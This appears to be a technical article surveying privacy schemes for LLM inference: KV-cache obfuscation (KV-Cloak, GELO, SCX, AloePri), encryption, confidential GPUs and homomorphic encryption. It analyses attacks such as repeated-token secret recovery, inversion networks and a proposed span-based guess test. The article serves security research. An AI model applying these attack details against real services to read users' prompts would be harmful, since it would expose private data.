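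But new secrets only stop old estimates from working. After another round of repeated tokens, the attack was back at 100%. Since about 2,000 tokens are enough, changing the secrets every day or every hour would do little against an attacker who can keep submitting prompts. Each customer would need different secrets, and preferably each request would too. Even then, a request that includes text from a stranger, such as a long web page, could contain the repeated tokens.

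The published design doesn't include such changes. Luo and colleagues say long-running services need an efficient way to rotate the secrets, but they leave it to future work. Rotation would also make caches harder to reuse, because the TEE would have to keep the old secrets for as long as it needs blocks that it scrambled with them.

Yi and colleagues sent KV-Cloak's developers a detailed report on 3 November 2026, and the developers acknowledged the vulnerability on 17 November. There was no sign of a public patch or security advisory by early December. Yi and colleagues replace the mixing with VeilKV's encryption rather than propose a repair.

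## Does it help to draw a new secret for every batch?

A new secret for every batch stops the attack that broke KV-Cloak, because an attacker who works out the secret for one batch can't use it on the next. In GELO, which Belikov and Fedotov built on this idea, the TEE hides the hidden states from the GPU with a random matrix that it uses for one batch and then discards. But the matrix still leaves some properties of the batch visible, and an attacker with the public model could probably use one of them to check guesses at the user's text.

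### Mixing the tokens of a batch

GELO splits each attention step between a trusted confidential GPU and an ordinary one. Let $H$ contain the hidden states of all $n$ tokens in a batch, with one row of $d$ entries per token.

1. The TEE draws a random invertible matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and computes $U=AH$.
2. The ordinary GPU multiplies $U$ by the public query, key and value weights and returns the results.
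3. The TEE multiplies each result by $A^{-1}$, which leaves the ordinary query, key or value:

$$A^{-1}(AH)W = HW$$

The plain keys and values exist only inside the TEE, which also applies RoPE and computes attention. GELO therefore works with current models, including those with grouped-query attention. The confidential GPU must still store the cache, though, and an operator who wanted to move it to ordinary memory would have to protect it some other way.

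In KV-Shield, each row the GPU sees still belongs to one token. GELO multiplies on the left, so each row of $U$ is a weighted sum of all the tokens in the batch, and sorting its entries doesn't identify a token. GELO also leaves the weights unchanged, so comparing them with the originals reveals nothing.

A batch of two tokens with three entries each shows the calculation:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}5&0&10\\0&5&5\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad U=AH=\begin{pmatrix}3&4&10\\-4&3&-5\end{pmatrix}$$

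If one column of the weights is (1, 1, 0), the GPU gets 7 and −1. The TEE then computes 0.6 × 7 − 0.8 × (−1) = 5 and 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × (−1) = 5. These are the results the ordinary model would have produced for the two tokens.

Mixing hides almost nothing when the batch has only one token, because $A$ is then a single number and the GPU receives the hidden state multiplied by it. While a model generates its answer, each conversation adds one token per step, so the TEE has to combine many conversations or add random rows. Belikov and Fedotov recommend mixing the requests of several users.

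In a test on 1,000 web texts, Llama 2 7B's first choice for the next token was always the same with GELO as without it when the model used 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, it was the same in 98.8% or 99.8% of cases, depending on the format.

### What an orthogonal matrix reveals

The matrix in the example is orthogonal ($A^\top A=I$), so the TEE can undo it with the transpose. But, like KV-Cloak's $S$, it cancels in a product that the attacker can compute:

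$$U^\top U = H^\top A^\top A H = H^\top H$$

In the example, both products are

$$\begin{pmatrix}25&0&50\\0&25&25\\50&25&125\end{pmatrix}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the sum, over all tokens, of entry $i$ of the token's hidden state times entry $j$, so it shows how the two entries vary together. The attacker can also compute $UU^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues as $HH^\top$, the table of dot products between tokens.

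Neither product gives the hidden states directly, but $H^\top H$ lets an attacker narrow the search to the directions in which they vary most. Belikov and Fedotov found that about 123 of the 4,096 directions account for most of the variation in hidden states from the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B.

One remedy is to use a general invertible matrix, for which $A^\top A$ doesn't cancel. The TEE then has to compute an inverse for every batch, and the work grows with $n^3$. Some matrices also magnify rounding errors badly, so the TEE has to check each matrix's condition number, which measures this magnification, and reject the matrix if the number is 100 or more.

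The other remedy keeps $A$ orthogonal and adds secret random rows $S$ to the batch before mixing. The attacker then gets only a sum:

$$U^\top U = H^\top H + S^\top S$$

Belikov and Fedotov call these shield rows. They recommend making them about 5% of the batch and 4 to 10 times as long as a typical hidden state. Each one takes the place of a user's token.

### Attacks with and without shields

Recovering $H$ from $U$ resembles separating the voices in a room using recordings that each contain all of them, a problem called blind source separation. The standard method, independent component analysis, relies on the values in a mixture following a bell curve more closely than the values in the original signals. Belikov and Fedotov tried this and two related methods on batches of 64 to 1,024 tokens. They measured the cosine between each recovered vector and the true one, where 1 means the same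 direction.

With shield rows no longer than ordinary hidden states, the attack partly worked. The median cosine similarity was between 0.42 and 0.53, and in batches of 256 or more the best-recovered 5% of tokens reached about 0.97 or higher. In a batch of 512, that would be about 25 tokens recovered almost exactly. With shield rows ten times as long, the threshold for the best 5% fell below 0.28. GELO with an orthogonal matrix therefore depends on long shield rows.

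Belikov and Fedotov also gave the attacker the exact hidden states of some tokens in the batch, which did little to expose the others. The cosine for the best 5% fell from 0.341 with no known tokens to around 0.2 with 100, then rose to about 0.4 with 240. They explain that removing the known tokens from the mixture also removes part of the signal from the unknown ones. They don't explain why this test starts at 0.341 when the general attack did so much better against weak shields.

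Hidden states from the same text are related, and a neural network might learn to exploit that. Belikov and Fedotov trained a transformer with about 60 million parameters to tell which texts had contributed tokens to a batch. The table shows how much probability it gave to the right texts in batches it hadn't seen. Random guessing would score 0.0625. The last two columns differ in the model that turned the candidate texts into vectors for comparison.

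| Shield rows | Share of batch | Length relative to real rows | Llama 2 vectors | Qwen vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to real hidden states | 5% | 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Random, bell curve | 5% | 10 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Similar to real hidden states | 5% | 10 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Similar to real hidden states | 1–14% | 5–30 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Blind source separation failed against these shields, but this attacker still detected texts far more often than chance. The last row shows that a failed attack doesn't prove the shields hide the information. The attacker that used Llama 2 vectors did barely better than guessing, but the one that used Qwen vectors scored 0.54 against the same kind of shields, so the information was still in the batch.

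In a harder test, the network had to reconstruct the hidden states themselves, where chance was about 0.065. The number of texts in the batch mattered more than the shields. Without shields, the network scored 0.07 or less when the batch held 32 to 64 texts of 4 to 8 tokens each. It scored 0.22 with 4 to 8 texts of 32 to 64 tokens, and 0.44 with four texts of 64 tokens. Adding shield rows five times as long as the real ones to batches of four texts lowered the score only to 0.41 in one of two training setups and to 0.27 in the other. Real prompts often have hundreds of tokens, so a batch of 512 tokens might contain only one or two texts.

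As a further precaution, GELO's TEE computes the first few layers and the last one by itself. This makes sense for the first layer, where every possible hidden state is in the public embedding table. The TEE also checks for unusual token frequencies, such as a prompt that repeats one token, and inserts random tokens when it finds them. Repetition matters less in deeper layers. Of 10 million hidden states from the tenth layer, 16.4% were exact duplicates, but almost all of these came from the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Excluding those tokens, 0.148% were duplicates.

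### A property that no mixing matrix hides

Every row of $U$ is a weighted sum of the rows of $H$. Because $A$ has an inverse, every row of $H$ is also a weighted sum of the rows of $U$. The two sets of rows therefore span the same space, whatever invertible matrix the TEE draws.

In the example, this space is the plane where the third entry equals twice the first entry, plus the second. Both hidden states, (5, 0, 10) and (0, 5, 5), lie in this plane, and so do both rows of $U$, (3, 4, 10) and (−4, 3, −5). An attacker can find this rule from $U$ alone and use it to test guesses. The guess (5, 0, 10) passes, but (0, 10, 5) fails because 2 × 0 + 10 is 10, not 5.

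In Llama 2 7B, the hidden states of a batch of 512 tokens span at most 512 of 4,096 dimensions, so the hidden state of a wrong guess would almost never lie exactly in that space. The attacker could run a collision attack, accepting the candidate token whose hidden state fits the space. Neither of GELO's remedies prevents this, because a general invertible matrix preserves the space just as an orthogonal one does, and a few dozen shield rows enlarge it only slightly. Keeping the first layers in the TEE doesn't help, since the attacker can compute the deeper hidden states for any guessed text. If the batch included tokens from other users, the attacker could recover several texts side by side.

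Belikov and Fedotov argue that $U$ can't determine $H$, because for any invertible matrix $R$ the pair $AR^{-1}$ and $RH$ gives the same $U$. Their argument holds if $H$ can contain any numbers. But hardly any choice of $R$ makes $RH$ a set of hidden states that the model would produce from text, and the attacker can compute which hidden states it does produce. Belikov and Fedotov mention that some properties, such as rank, survive mixing, but none of their attacks tests guesses against the space.

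Finding out how well this works would take an experiment, and nobody appears to have published one. Rounding moves the true hidden states slightly out of the space, and wrong guesses may come close to it because hidden states concentrate in few directions.

The same property weakens the argument that attackers gain nothing by collecting batches. Belikov and Fedotov's argument assumes that the mixing matrices are independent and that the hidden states are too. Requests that begin with the same instructions violate the second assumption. If two batches of 512 tokens have one hidden state in common, their spaces should normally intersect only along that vector, which would reveal its direction without any guessing. A server that computes a shared opening once and caches the result would avoid many of these repeats. Belikov and Fedotov tried a method that combines ten batches and got cosines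 of only about 0.2, but it relies on statistical patterns and doesn't intersect the spaces.

Yi and colleagues similarly point out that, in the schemes they call shuffled obfuscation, drawing a secret at random doesn't remove a property that every possible secret preserves. They list GELO as a related design but didn't attack it.

The test would fail if the batch had at least as many independent rows as a hidden state has entries, because every guess would then fit. For Llama 2 7B, that means 4,096 rows, and batches that large take a lot of computation.

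### Why the two speed tests disagree

Belikov and Fedotov report that GELO adds an overhead of 20 to 33% for batches of 64 to 4,096 tokens and 50% for batches of 8,192. In a separate test against a different baseline, speed fell from 3,679 to 669 tokens per second.

The first test used random data and two processes on different GPUs in one machine. The baseline sent the same data to the second GPU without mixing it. The table breaks down the time taken for a batch of 512.

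| Step | GELO | Offloading without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the matrix $A$ | 2.32 ms | – |
| Mix | 0.20 ms | – |
| Multiply by the weights | 0.44 ms | 0.44 ms |
| Undo the mixing | 0.27 ms | – |
| Copy data between the processes | 14.19 ms | 14.12 ms |
| Total | 17.42 ms | 14.57 ms |

The overhead is only about 20% because both versions spend most of their time copying. Without the copying, GELO would take 3.23 milliseconds, about seven times as long as the baseline's 0.44. Faster copying would reduce the total time but increase GELO's percentage overhead.

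In this test, the trusted GPU spent 2.79 milliseconds protecting a multiplication that took 0.44 milliseconds, so if it were as fast as the other GPU, it would finish sooner by doing the multiplication itself. The TEE could draw the matrices in advance, since they don't depend on the data, but mixing and unmixing still took 0.47 milliseconds, slightly longer than the multiplication.

GELO looks better when we count multiplications. Mixing the hidden states and unmixing the queries, keys and values takes the TEE $4n^2d$ multiplications, and offloading saves it $3nd^2$. For a batch of 512 tokens in Llama 2 7B, the TEE does one sixth as many multiplications as it saves. The two are equal at $n=\tfrac34 d$, or 3,072 tokens. In larger batches the TEE does more multiplications than it saves, including in a batch of 4,096, which is large enough to hide the space spanned by the tokens.

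The possible gain is limited in any case. Belikov and Fedotov count about 67 million multiplications per token in each layer of Llama 2 7B for the attention projections, and 135 million for the feed-forward step, which GELO leaves in the TEE. Even if offloading all four projections added no overhead, a confidential GPU could serve at most one and a half times as many tokens. If only the query, key and value projections are offloaded, the limit is about one and a third times as many. Belikov and Fedotov want to extend GELO to the feed-forward step in future work.

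The second test ran a real model, CodeLlama-7B, on a machine with four RTX 3090 cards. One card acted as the TEE and the other three did the offloaded multiplications. The test covered only prompt processing, with two prompts of 256 tokens each at a time. This time the baseline ran the model locally without offloading, so all of GELO's communication counted as overhead.

The prototype transferred 16.2 GiB in 1,024 remote calls, and the multiplications took only 1.76% of the calls' total time. Belikov and Fedotov blame Python, the socket connections and the scheduling of calls. That is plausible, because GELO has to move only about 1 MiB per token with 16-bit numbers. Matching the baseline's speed would take roughly 3.6 GiB per second, which is well within the capacity of a modern connection between GPUs. Better software could therefore recover much of the lost speed. So far, however, adding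 three GPUs has made the model 5.5 times slower, even though the trusted card in this test didn't have to run in a confidential mode.

GELO leaves side channels out of its security analysis, as is common. *SoK* (Yaluhin, 2026), a survey of confidential inference, found that every scheme it covered ignored the side channels to which trusted hardware is most exposed. The survey compares five families of methods, including those that combine a TEE with obfuscation, as GELO does, on performance, answer quality and how well they fit real threats. No family did well on more than two of the three criteria.

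### SCX gives the secret to the user

Mu Yuan, Lan Zhang and colleagues presented SCX at the networking conference SIGCOMM in September 2025. Yuan and Zhang had earlier designed STIP, in which the model developer permutes the weights. In SCX, the secret belongs to the user. It is used to encode the cached keys and values so that the cloud can neither recover the input nor predict the next token alone, according to the abstract (ACM SIGCOMM, 2025). The researchers call this encoding stateless. The cloud does the heavy computation, but the user's device has to help with every token, so the model couldn't continue a long task while the device was offline.

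The abstract doesn't describe the encoding. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the paper, the encoding uses a permutation of the tokens, redundant embeddings and noise from a Laplace distribution. The device encodes the input, the cloud computes with an encoded cache, and the device decodes the output.

Permuting the tokens is difficult in models that generate text, because a mask in the attention step keeps each token from attending to later ones. If the cloud processes a shuffled prompt, it needs a matching mask, which reveals the original order, since a token that may attend to exactly five tokens must be the fifth. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *STIP*, their paper on the earlier scheme, that this mask makes an exact computation on reordered tokens infeasible. SCX must get around the problem, perhaps by having the device do part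 of the attention step, but OwnYourAI's summary doesn't explain how.

According to the abstract, the method causes no loss of quality, but noise normally changes a model's answers. Both can be true only if the device can cancel the noise or its effect, which is simple after a matrix multiplication but much harder after softmax.

According to its abstract, SCX takes 36 milliseconds on LLaMA-7B, orders of magnitude faster than cryptography or memory isolation. OwnYourAI describes the 36 milliseconds as the time to process a prompt and compares it with 17 seconds for running everything in a TEE. For longer contexts, it gives a speedup of only 10.3 times. A time of 17 seconds suggests a TEE on an ordinary processor rather than a confidential GPU, so the comparison is probably a poor guide to current confidential hardware. STIP took 31.7 milliseconds on LLaMA2-7B, though SCX and STIP may have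 been tested on different hardware and prompts.

As evidence of security, OwnYourAI cites a proof that the cloud can't generate correct tokens without the user's secret, and a differential-privacy bound from the noise. It also claims resistance to attacks that try the whole vocabulary, use a language model to restore the text, or fit the encoding from examples. The proof doesn't establish privacy, because a cloud that can't predict the next token might still be able to read the prompt. Permutation alone wouldn't prevent that, as Pal and colleagues showed with their attack on shuffled hidden states. SCX's privacy therefore depends on the redundant embeddings, the noise, and whether the device changes the secret often enough. No independent attack on SCX seems to have appeared.

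### Can noise replace a fresh secret?

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* describes AloePri, a scheme that keeps the same secret for every request and relies on noise to hide it. Researchers at ByteDance and Nanjing University designed it for customers who rent computing power from an untrusted cloud. Before using the service, the customer draws a secret permutation of the vocabulary, so that the number for one word stands for another. The customer rearranges the embeddings and the output layer to match, disguises all the model's weights with random noise and invertible matrices, and uploads the result.

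After that, the customer's computer only translates token numbers in each direction. The cloud runs the disguised model with ordinary software such as vLLM, including its usual KV cache. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, AloePri ran about as fast as the unprotected model and lost 0 to 3.5% in accuracy. Several existing attacks recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens.

Drawing a new secret for every batch would not be feasible, because the customer would have to upload the whole model again each time, about 671 GB at one byte per parameter. Until the secret changes, every word keeps the same number. If the cloud learns the text of a single request, for example because the customer submitted a public document, it can match the words to their numbers and recognise them in all other requests. The designers do consider an attacker who counts token frequencies over time.

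A stronger attack might also recover more than 5%. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, August 2026) attacked nine schemes that shuffle the vocabulary, mix embeddings, substitute words or add noise. The attacker first imitates the defence on its own text and trains a network to recover the tokens from the disguised vectors. Earlier attacks stopped there. DeepInvert then trains the network further on the victim's vectors, without knowing their text, by hiding parts of the input and training the network to give consistent answers anyway.

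DeepInvert identified 73.5% of tokens in film reviews protected by ObfusLM, a 2025 scheme that combines a shuffled vocabulary with mixed embeddings. The best earlier attack identified 26.2%. In medical questions sent to LLaMA3-8B, DeepInvert identified 80.4% of all tokens and 76.9% of the sensitive ones. In one example, it recovered the patient's age (32), sex, emergency department visit and use of fluoxetine, but it gave her pulse as 110 instead of 132 and garbled her temperature.

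For simple tasks such as classifying a whole sentence, some noise-based schemes stayed useful while limiting how much DeepInvert recovered. But for generating text, which is what a KV cache is for, Huang and colleagues found that schemes either kept enough information for the attack to work or lost too much for the model to be useful.

They didn't test AloePri, SCX or GELO, and the results may not carry over. AloePri also transforms the weights throughout the model, which lets it use more noise for the same accuracy. GELO draws fresh matrices, so an attacker has fewer vectors with the same disguise to learn from. But everything about GELO is public except its random numbers, so an attacker can imitate it exactly and produce unlimited training examples. Belikov and Fedotov say they have no cryptographic proof. Their case rests partly on the failure of one 60-million-parameter network, and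 a better-trained one might succeed, since DeepInvert nearly tripled the success of earlier attacks on ObfusLM through better training alone.

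## When is encryption or confidential hardware the better choice?

Ordinary encryption is the better choice while a cache is in storage (data at rest) or moving over a network (data in transit), because nobody has to compute on it then. KV-Shield tries to protect data in use, which is harder. The alternatives for that are confidential GPUs and homomorphic encryption.

KV-Cloak disguises caches at rest, where encryption would also work. Its designers rejected encryption because they found it too slow, but their measurement is weak evidence of how fast encryption can be.

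### How slow is AES?

The usual cipher for stored data is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Luo and colleagues report that AES adds 3,020.9 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache on LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 15.41 for KV-Cloak. Computing the same cache from the prompt took 3,438.5 milliseconds per gigabyte, so encrypting the cache would remove most of the time saved by storing it.

Luo and colleagues' AES test processed about 0.33 GB per second. Server processors have special AES instructions and are much faster. Cao (2026), in *Encrypting KV cache at rest using LMCache*, puts the speed at 4 to 8 GB per second per core. At that rate, one core takes 125 to 250 milliseconds to encrypt a gigabyte, or 250 to 500 to encrypt and decrypt it. Luo and colleagues ran a serial PyTorch program without custom GPU code, intended as a worst case.

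Cao's figure is a rule of thumb from a developer promoting the feature, but a measurement on different software supports it. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured the encrypted connection between a processor and a confidential GPU. Traffic in both directions reached 40.4 GB per second, or about 25 milliseconds per gigabyte. When they switched off the processor's AES instructions, the speed fell to 5.5 GB per second, still 17 times the speed in Luo and colleagues' test.

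AES on several cores can come close to KV-Cloak's speed. AES has also had decades of public analysis, whereas Yi and colleagues broke KV-Cloak within a year of its presentation.

### VeilKV encrypts each request separately

VeilKV, which Yi and colleagues propose as a replacement for KV-Cloak, encrypts the cache's bytes with AES-128 in counter mode. AES uses a secret key and a counter to produce a stream of random-looking bits, and the program flips each cache bit where the stream has a 1. If four bits of the cache are 0110 and the stream is 1010, the program stores 1100. Flipping the same bits again restores 0110.

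The restored cache matches the original bit for bit, so VeilKV avoids KV-Cloak's rounding errors. Repeating a token exposed KV-Cloak's secrets, but it doesn't help an attacker against VeilKV, because equal blocks look unrelated when encrypted with different parts of the stream.

If two caches were encrypted with the same part of the stream, an attacker could combine them to cancel out the stream and learn where the original bits differ. VeilKV therefore gives every request a nonce, a number that it may use only once. A database records these nonces and rejects any repeat, even after the service restarts.

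Counter mode doesn't prevent tampering. Flipping a stored bit flips the same bit of the restored cache, so an operator could alter what the model attends to without knowing the key. To detect this, VeilKV computes an authentication tag, a short code that only someone with the key can produce. The tag covers the encrypted bytes and their model, layer, block, owner, request and epoch, which identifies the version of the key. If an operator replaces one customer's block with another's, the tag no longer matches and VeilKV doesn't decrypt the block. Each tag also depends on the one before it, so VeilKV can detect missing or reordered blocks.

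Many requests begin with the same public instructions, and encrypting each copy separately would waste space. VeilKV stores such a prefix once and links each customer's private text to the prefix's last tag. Requests share only text that the service has declared public, which should also prevent timing attacks in which one customer guesses another's prompt.

Yi and colleagues restored 48,160 caches protected by VeilKV, and every one matched the original exactly. VeilKV also rejected all 493,640 attempts to use altered, shortened or misattributed data. These tests show that the program implements its rules correctly. Its secrecy depends on AES and on how well the service guards the keys, and the prototype only simulates the hardware that would release those keys. VeilKV also relies on nobody being able to replace its nonce database with an older copy, which would make it accept a nonce twice.

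The table gives median times on LLaMA-3.1-8B for prompts of 32 to 767 tokens, beside KV-Cloak without folded weights.

| Operation | VeilKV, shortest to longest prompts | KV-Cloak |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the cache | 103 to 555 ms | 32 to 33 ms |
| Restore the cache | 37 to 494 ms | 50 to 52 ms |

VeilKV restores the shortest prompts faster than KV-Cloak but takes almost ten times as long to restore the longest. The comparison favours KV-Cloak in one respect, because VeilKV's times include copying the cache between the GPU and main memory, while KV-Cloak's data stays on the GPU during the test. A service that stores the cache off the GPU has to copy it under either scheme.

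Neither copying nor AES encryption accounts for most of VeilKV's time. The largest cache is only about 0.2 GB. One core could encrypt that in 25 to 50 milliseconds at Cao's rates, and Yi and colleagues gave the program 16 threads. Copying it at 10 GB per second would take another 20 milliseconds.

The remaining time may come from handling many small pieces. A 767-token prompt fills 48 blocks, each with separate pieces for the keys and values of 32 layers, which makes 3,072 pieces. At 555 milliseconds, each piece would take about 0.18 milliseconds, which is plausible for a Python prototype. The tags are also linked, so the program must compute them in order and extra threads help less. Larger pieces would probably make VeilKV much faster, but nobody has published such a version.

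Storing a cache is useful only if restoring it is faster than computing it again. For long prompts, the prototype takes roughly three seconds per gigabyte to restore a cache, which is close to the 3.4 seconds that Luo and colleagues measured for computing one. The two teams used different set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but the prototype may save little time.

### LMCache encrypts only the shared storage

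The cache manager LMCache added encryption in August 2026, but only for copies in shared storage. This protects against a storage administrator or a stranger who finds a badly configured storage bucket. It doesn't protect against an operator who can read the running server's memory, where the cache remains unencrypted.

LMCache uses AES-128 in GCM mode, which encrypts the data and produces an authentication tag in one operation. This adds 29 bytes to each chunk of cache: 12 for a random starting value, 16 for the tag and one for the format version. Chunks are typically hundreds of kilobytes or more, so the increase is negligible. If a tag doesn't match, LMCache treats the chunk as missing, and the model recomputes it.

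Cao expects encryption to add almost no delay because the data is encrypted on its way to storage, which is usually slower than AES. The post gives no measurements of a running service. The argument is sound for slow network storage, but a service with fast local drives might need several cores for encryption.

LMCache derives a separate encryption key for each customer from one master key and a customer label, so anyone who has the master key can derive all the others. The servers have the master key, so the encryption doesn't isolate customers from each other if an attacker takes over a server. Replacing the master key has to be done manually and makes all stored caches unusable.

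The names of the stored files also leak information. Each name contains the customer label and a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical text, so someone who can list the files can see when two customers have stored the same text. If the hash includes nothing secret, that person could also hash a guessed document and check whether a customer has stored it. Cao acknowledges the leak between customers and leaves the fix to later work.

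### Confidential GPUs compute at nearly full speed

Encrypted storage protects the cache until the model needs it again. If the cloud operator can read the server's memory, the service also needs a protected place to decrypt the cache and run the model. A confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU provides one, and it works with RoPE and grouped-query attention because the model doesn't change.

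Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU's own work. On Nvidia's B300, Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of normal speed. They explain that the GPU blocks outside access to its memory instead of encrypting it. Only the connection to the CPU needs encryption, and each transfer over it has to pass through a shared buffer.

In confidential mode, a single program's transfers to the GPU over this connection fell from 55.48 to 11.26 GB per second. Each transfer also has a fixed delay, which Yin and Wang estimate at about 330 microseconds, and transfers that would normally overlap run one at a time. The table shows the effect on four workloads.

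| Workload on one B300 | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B under light load | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −27.6% |
| Restoring a cache, Qwen2.5-3B, time to first token | 405 ms | 935 ms | +131% |

The Gemma model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Yin and Wang attribute the larger loss to the extra small transfers this routing requires.

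They traced the loss in a separate Qwen3.6-27B test to the six small lists of positions that the serving engine vLLM copies to the GPU at every step. In confidential mode, each copy took 1,389 microseconds instead of 31.7. Over the 1,138 recorded copies, the extra time accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost.

The relative loss is larger on faster GPUs, because the connection doesn't speed up with them. The same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. The delay in restoring a cache rose from 43% to 131%.

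### What better software recovered

By default, vLLM copies the results of one step while it prepares the next, which saves time only if the transfers can overlap. On a confidential B300, turning this option off raised the speed of Qwen3.6-27B from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Normal mode reached 4,522, so the change recovered 57% of the loss. The time to the first token after restoring a cache also fell from 935 to 413 milliseconds, compared with 405 in normal mode.

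Yin and Wang then moved the waiting to a separate thread so the main program could continue. They report in the abstract that this recovers up to 92% of the gap, but the figures in the paper don't support that. With 512 simultaneous requests, speed rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in normal mode. The new speed is 92% of normal, but the change closed only about half of the gap.

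Moving less data also helps. An RTX Pro 6000 server initially copied every cache block out of GPU memory for possible reuse. When it copied only blocks that had appeared at least twice, the data transferred fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB, and the time to the first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in showing that the losses are easy to repair. Their B300 results also come from single runs on hardware they no longer have. The large losses they report are less suspect because they make Phala's product look worse.

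### Independent measurements

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured a similar range of losses on other machines in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), with throughput 4 to 8% lower on Nvidia's H100. The loss shrank as they processed more requests at once or used longer inputs, because the GPU then spent more time computing for each transfer. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same trend on an H200.

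*An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026) compared two serving engines. On confidential GPUs, vLLM lost 1 to 13% of its throughput, depending on the model, while SGLang lost 3 to 66%, and often more than 20%. Delays for individual users often grew twice as much as the throughput loss would suggest, partly because requests had to queue.

Their most relevant result for stored caches is that, in confidential mode, swapping a cache out of the GPU and back could make requests take up to 50% longer than discarding the cache and recomputing it. This supports Yin and Wang's finding that confidential mode hurts cache transfers most, and it comes from researchers who don't share Yin and Wang's commercial interest. A confidential service should therefore keep caches on the GPU where it can, and test whether restoring them from elsewhere is faster than recomputing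 them.

Hardware could eventually reduce the overhead of transfers between a protected virtual machine and a device. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-IO are designed to do this, but according to *EnclaveX*, Nvidia's GPUs didn't yet support either in June 2026.

### OpenPcc lets the user check the machine first

A confidential GPU protects users only if they can verify that the service uses one. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source service, built on Intel TDX and an H100, that lets the user's device check this before sending a prompt.

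1. When the server starts, it creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key never leaves the confidential virtual machine.
2. The processor and GPU report which software and security settings they are running. Intel's verification service checks these reports and signs a combined one, which includes a fingerprint of the server's public key.
3. The user's device checks the signature, compares the software with a published version, and confirms that the public key matches the fingerprint.
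4. The device encrypts the prompt so that only this server can read it.

The third step stops an operator from showing a valid report for one machine while sending the prompt to another. It also means users have to trust Intel and Nvidia instead of the company that runs the service.

OpenPcc erases the cache before the response leaves the server. Nobody can then steal it from storage, but the model has to reprocess the whole conversation when the user sends another message. This makes OpenPcc a poor fit for coding agents, which save a lot of computation by reusing caches.

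In tests with Llama-3 8B, protection increased the time to the first token by a median of 6.73% and slowed generation by 3.78%, compared with an unprotected service with the same structure. The worst case was a single 32-token prompt, where the first token took 28.9% longer. Checking the machine takes about two seconds, but the device can reuse the result for several minutes.

The prototype also accepts processors that report missing security updates. A real service should probably reject those processors, because such updates often fix flaws in the TEE itself.

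### GIFT protects customers from each other

Confidential hardware keeps the operator from reading customers' data. It doesn't protect one customer from another if the serving software has a flaw, because all code inside the TEE can still read everyone's data.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, demonstrated an attack using a known code-execution flaw in older versions of vLLM. They changed the function that specifies which cache blocks the GPU uses for each request, so that it always returned the first user's blocks. Two simulated users then wrote "Hello, I am Alice" and "Hello, I am Bob", and the model greeted both as Alice. The GPU ran only its normal programs, so a defence that looks for malicious GPU code would have missed the attack.

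GIFT gives each user a separate encryption key, and the serving software handles only encrypted data. A small trusted program of 5,600 lines decrypts the data, controls the GPU, and records which user owns each region of its memory. The program checks each GPU operation before starting it and blocks any that would combine two users' data. In the example, it would stop the GPU from using Alice's cache to answer Bob.

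When GPU memory is full, the trusted program can store caches in its own protected part of main memory instead of encrypting them for the serving software. In one test, this reduced the throughput loss from 11% to 1.9%, which again suggests that it is better not to move caches across a security boundary.

The basic version trusts the operating system and lost up to 4.1% of throughput. GIFT-CC, which places the trusted program and GPU inside TEEs, lost up to 6.7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens for a larger one to check. The main practical limit is that developers must describe how data flows through each type of GPU operation. Shi and colleagues have done this for 29 types, partly by hand, and new types will need the same work.

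### Can the cache stay encrypted during computation?

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need for trusted hardware. The user encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and only the user can decrypt the answer. The keys and values in the cache also stay encrypted.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues justified KV-Shield by pointing out how slow homomorphic encryption is. One attention step took them 25.6 seconds with homomorphic encryption, about 140,000 times as long as the 0.00018 seconds it took without it.

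*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) has since made it practical to keep an encrypted KV cache. Its encryption scheme packs many numbers into one ciphertext and processes them together. At the largest common setting, a ciphertext has room for 32,768 numbers, but a hidden state in Llama-3-8B has only 4,096. Earlier methods filled the remaining space with zeros and wasted most of the work. Cachemir fills the ciphertext with eight interleaved copies of the hidden state and uses each copy for a different part of the matrix multiplication.

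Each operation also adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers. After a limited number of multiplications, the server has to run a slow step called bootstrapping before it can continue computing. Cachemir halves the time spent on bootstrapping through its placement of these steps within a layer.

On a GPU, Cachemir takes just under 100 seconds to generate each token with Llama-3-8B, so a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours. *OpenPcc* reports about 88 tokens per second for a model of the same size on a confidential H100, which is several thousand times faster.

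That is still less than the 138 seconds per token implied by Yang and colleagues' unoptimised test of KV-Shield, though the hardware was very different. Homomorphic encryption could suit a short answer that someone can wait an hour for, but not a chatbot.

Encryption's security depends on mathematics rather than on trust in a chip maker, but Yu and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server couldn't read the prompt, but it could return a wrong answer.

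### What a TEE still leaks

Every design that relies on a TEE inherits the weaknesses of the TEE's hardware. Encrypting memory hides its contents, but the operator still manages the machine and may see which parts of memory the protected program uses and when, an indirect leak known as a side channel.

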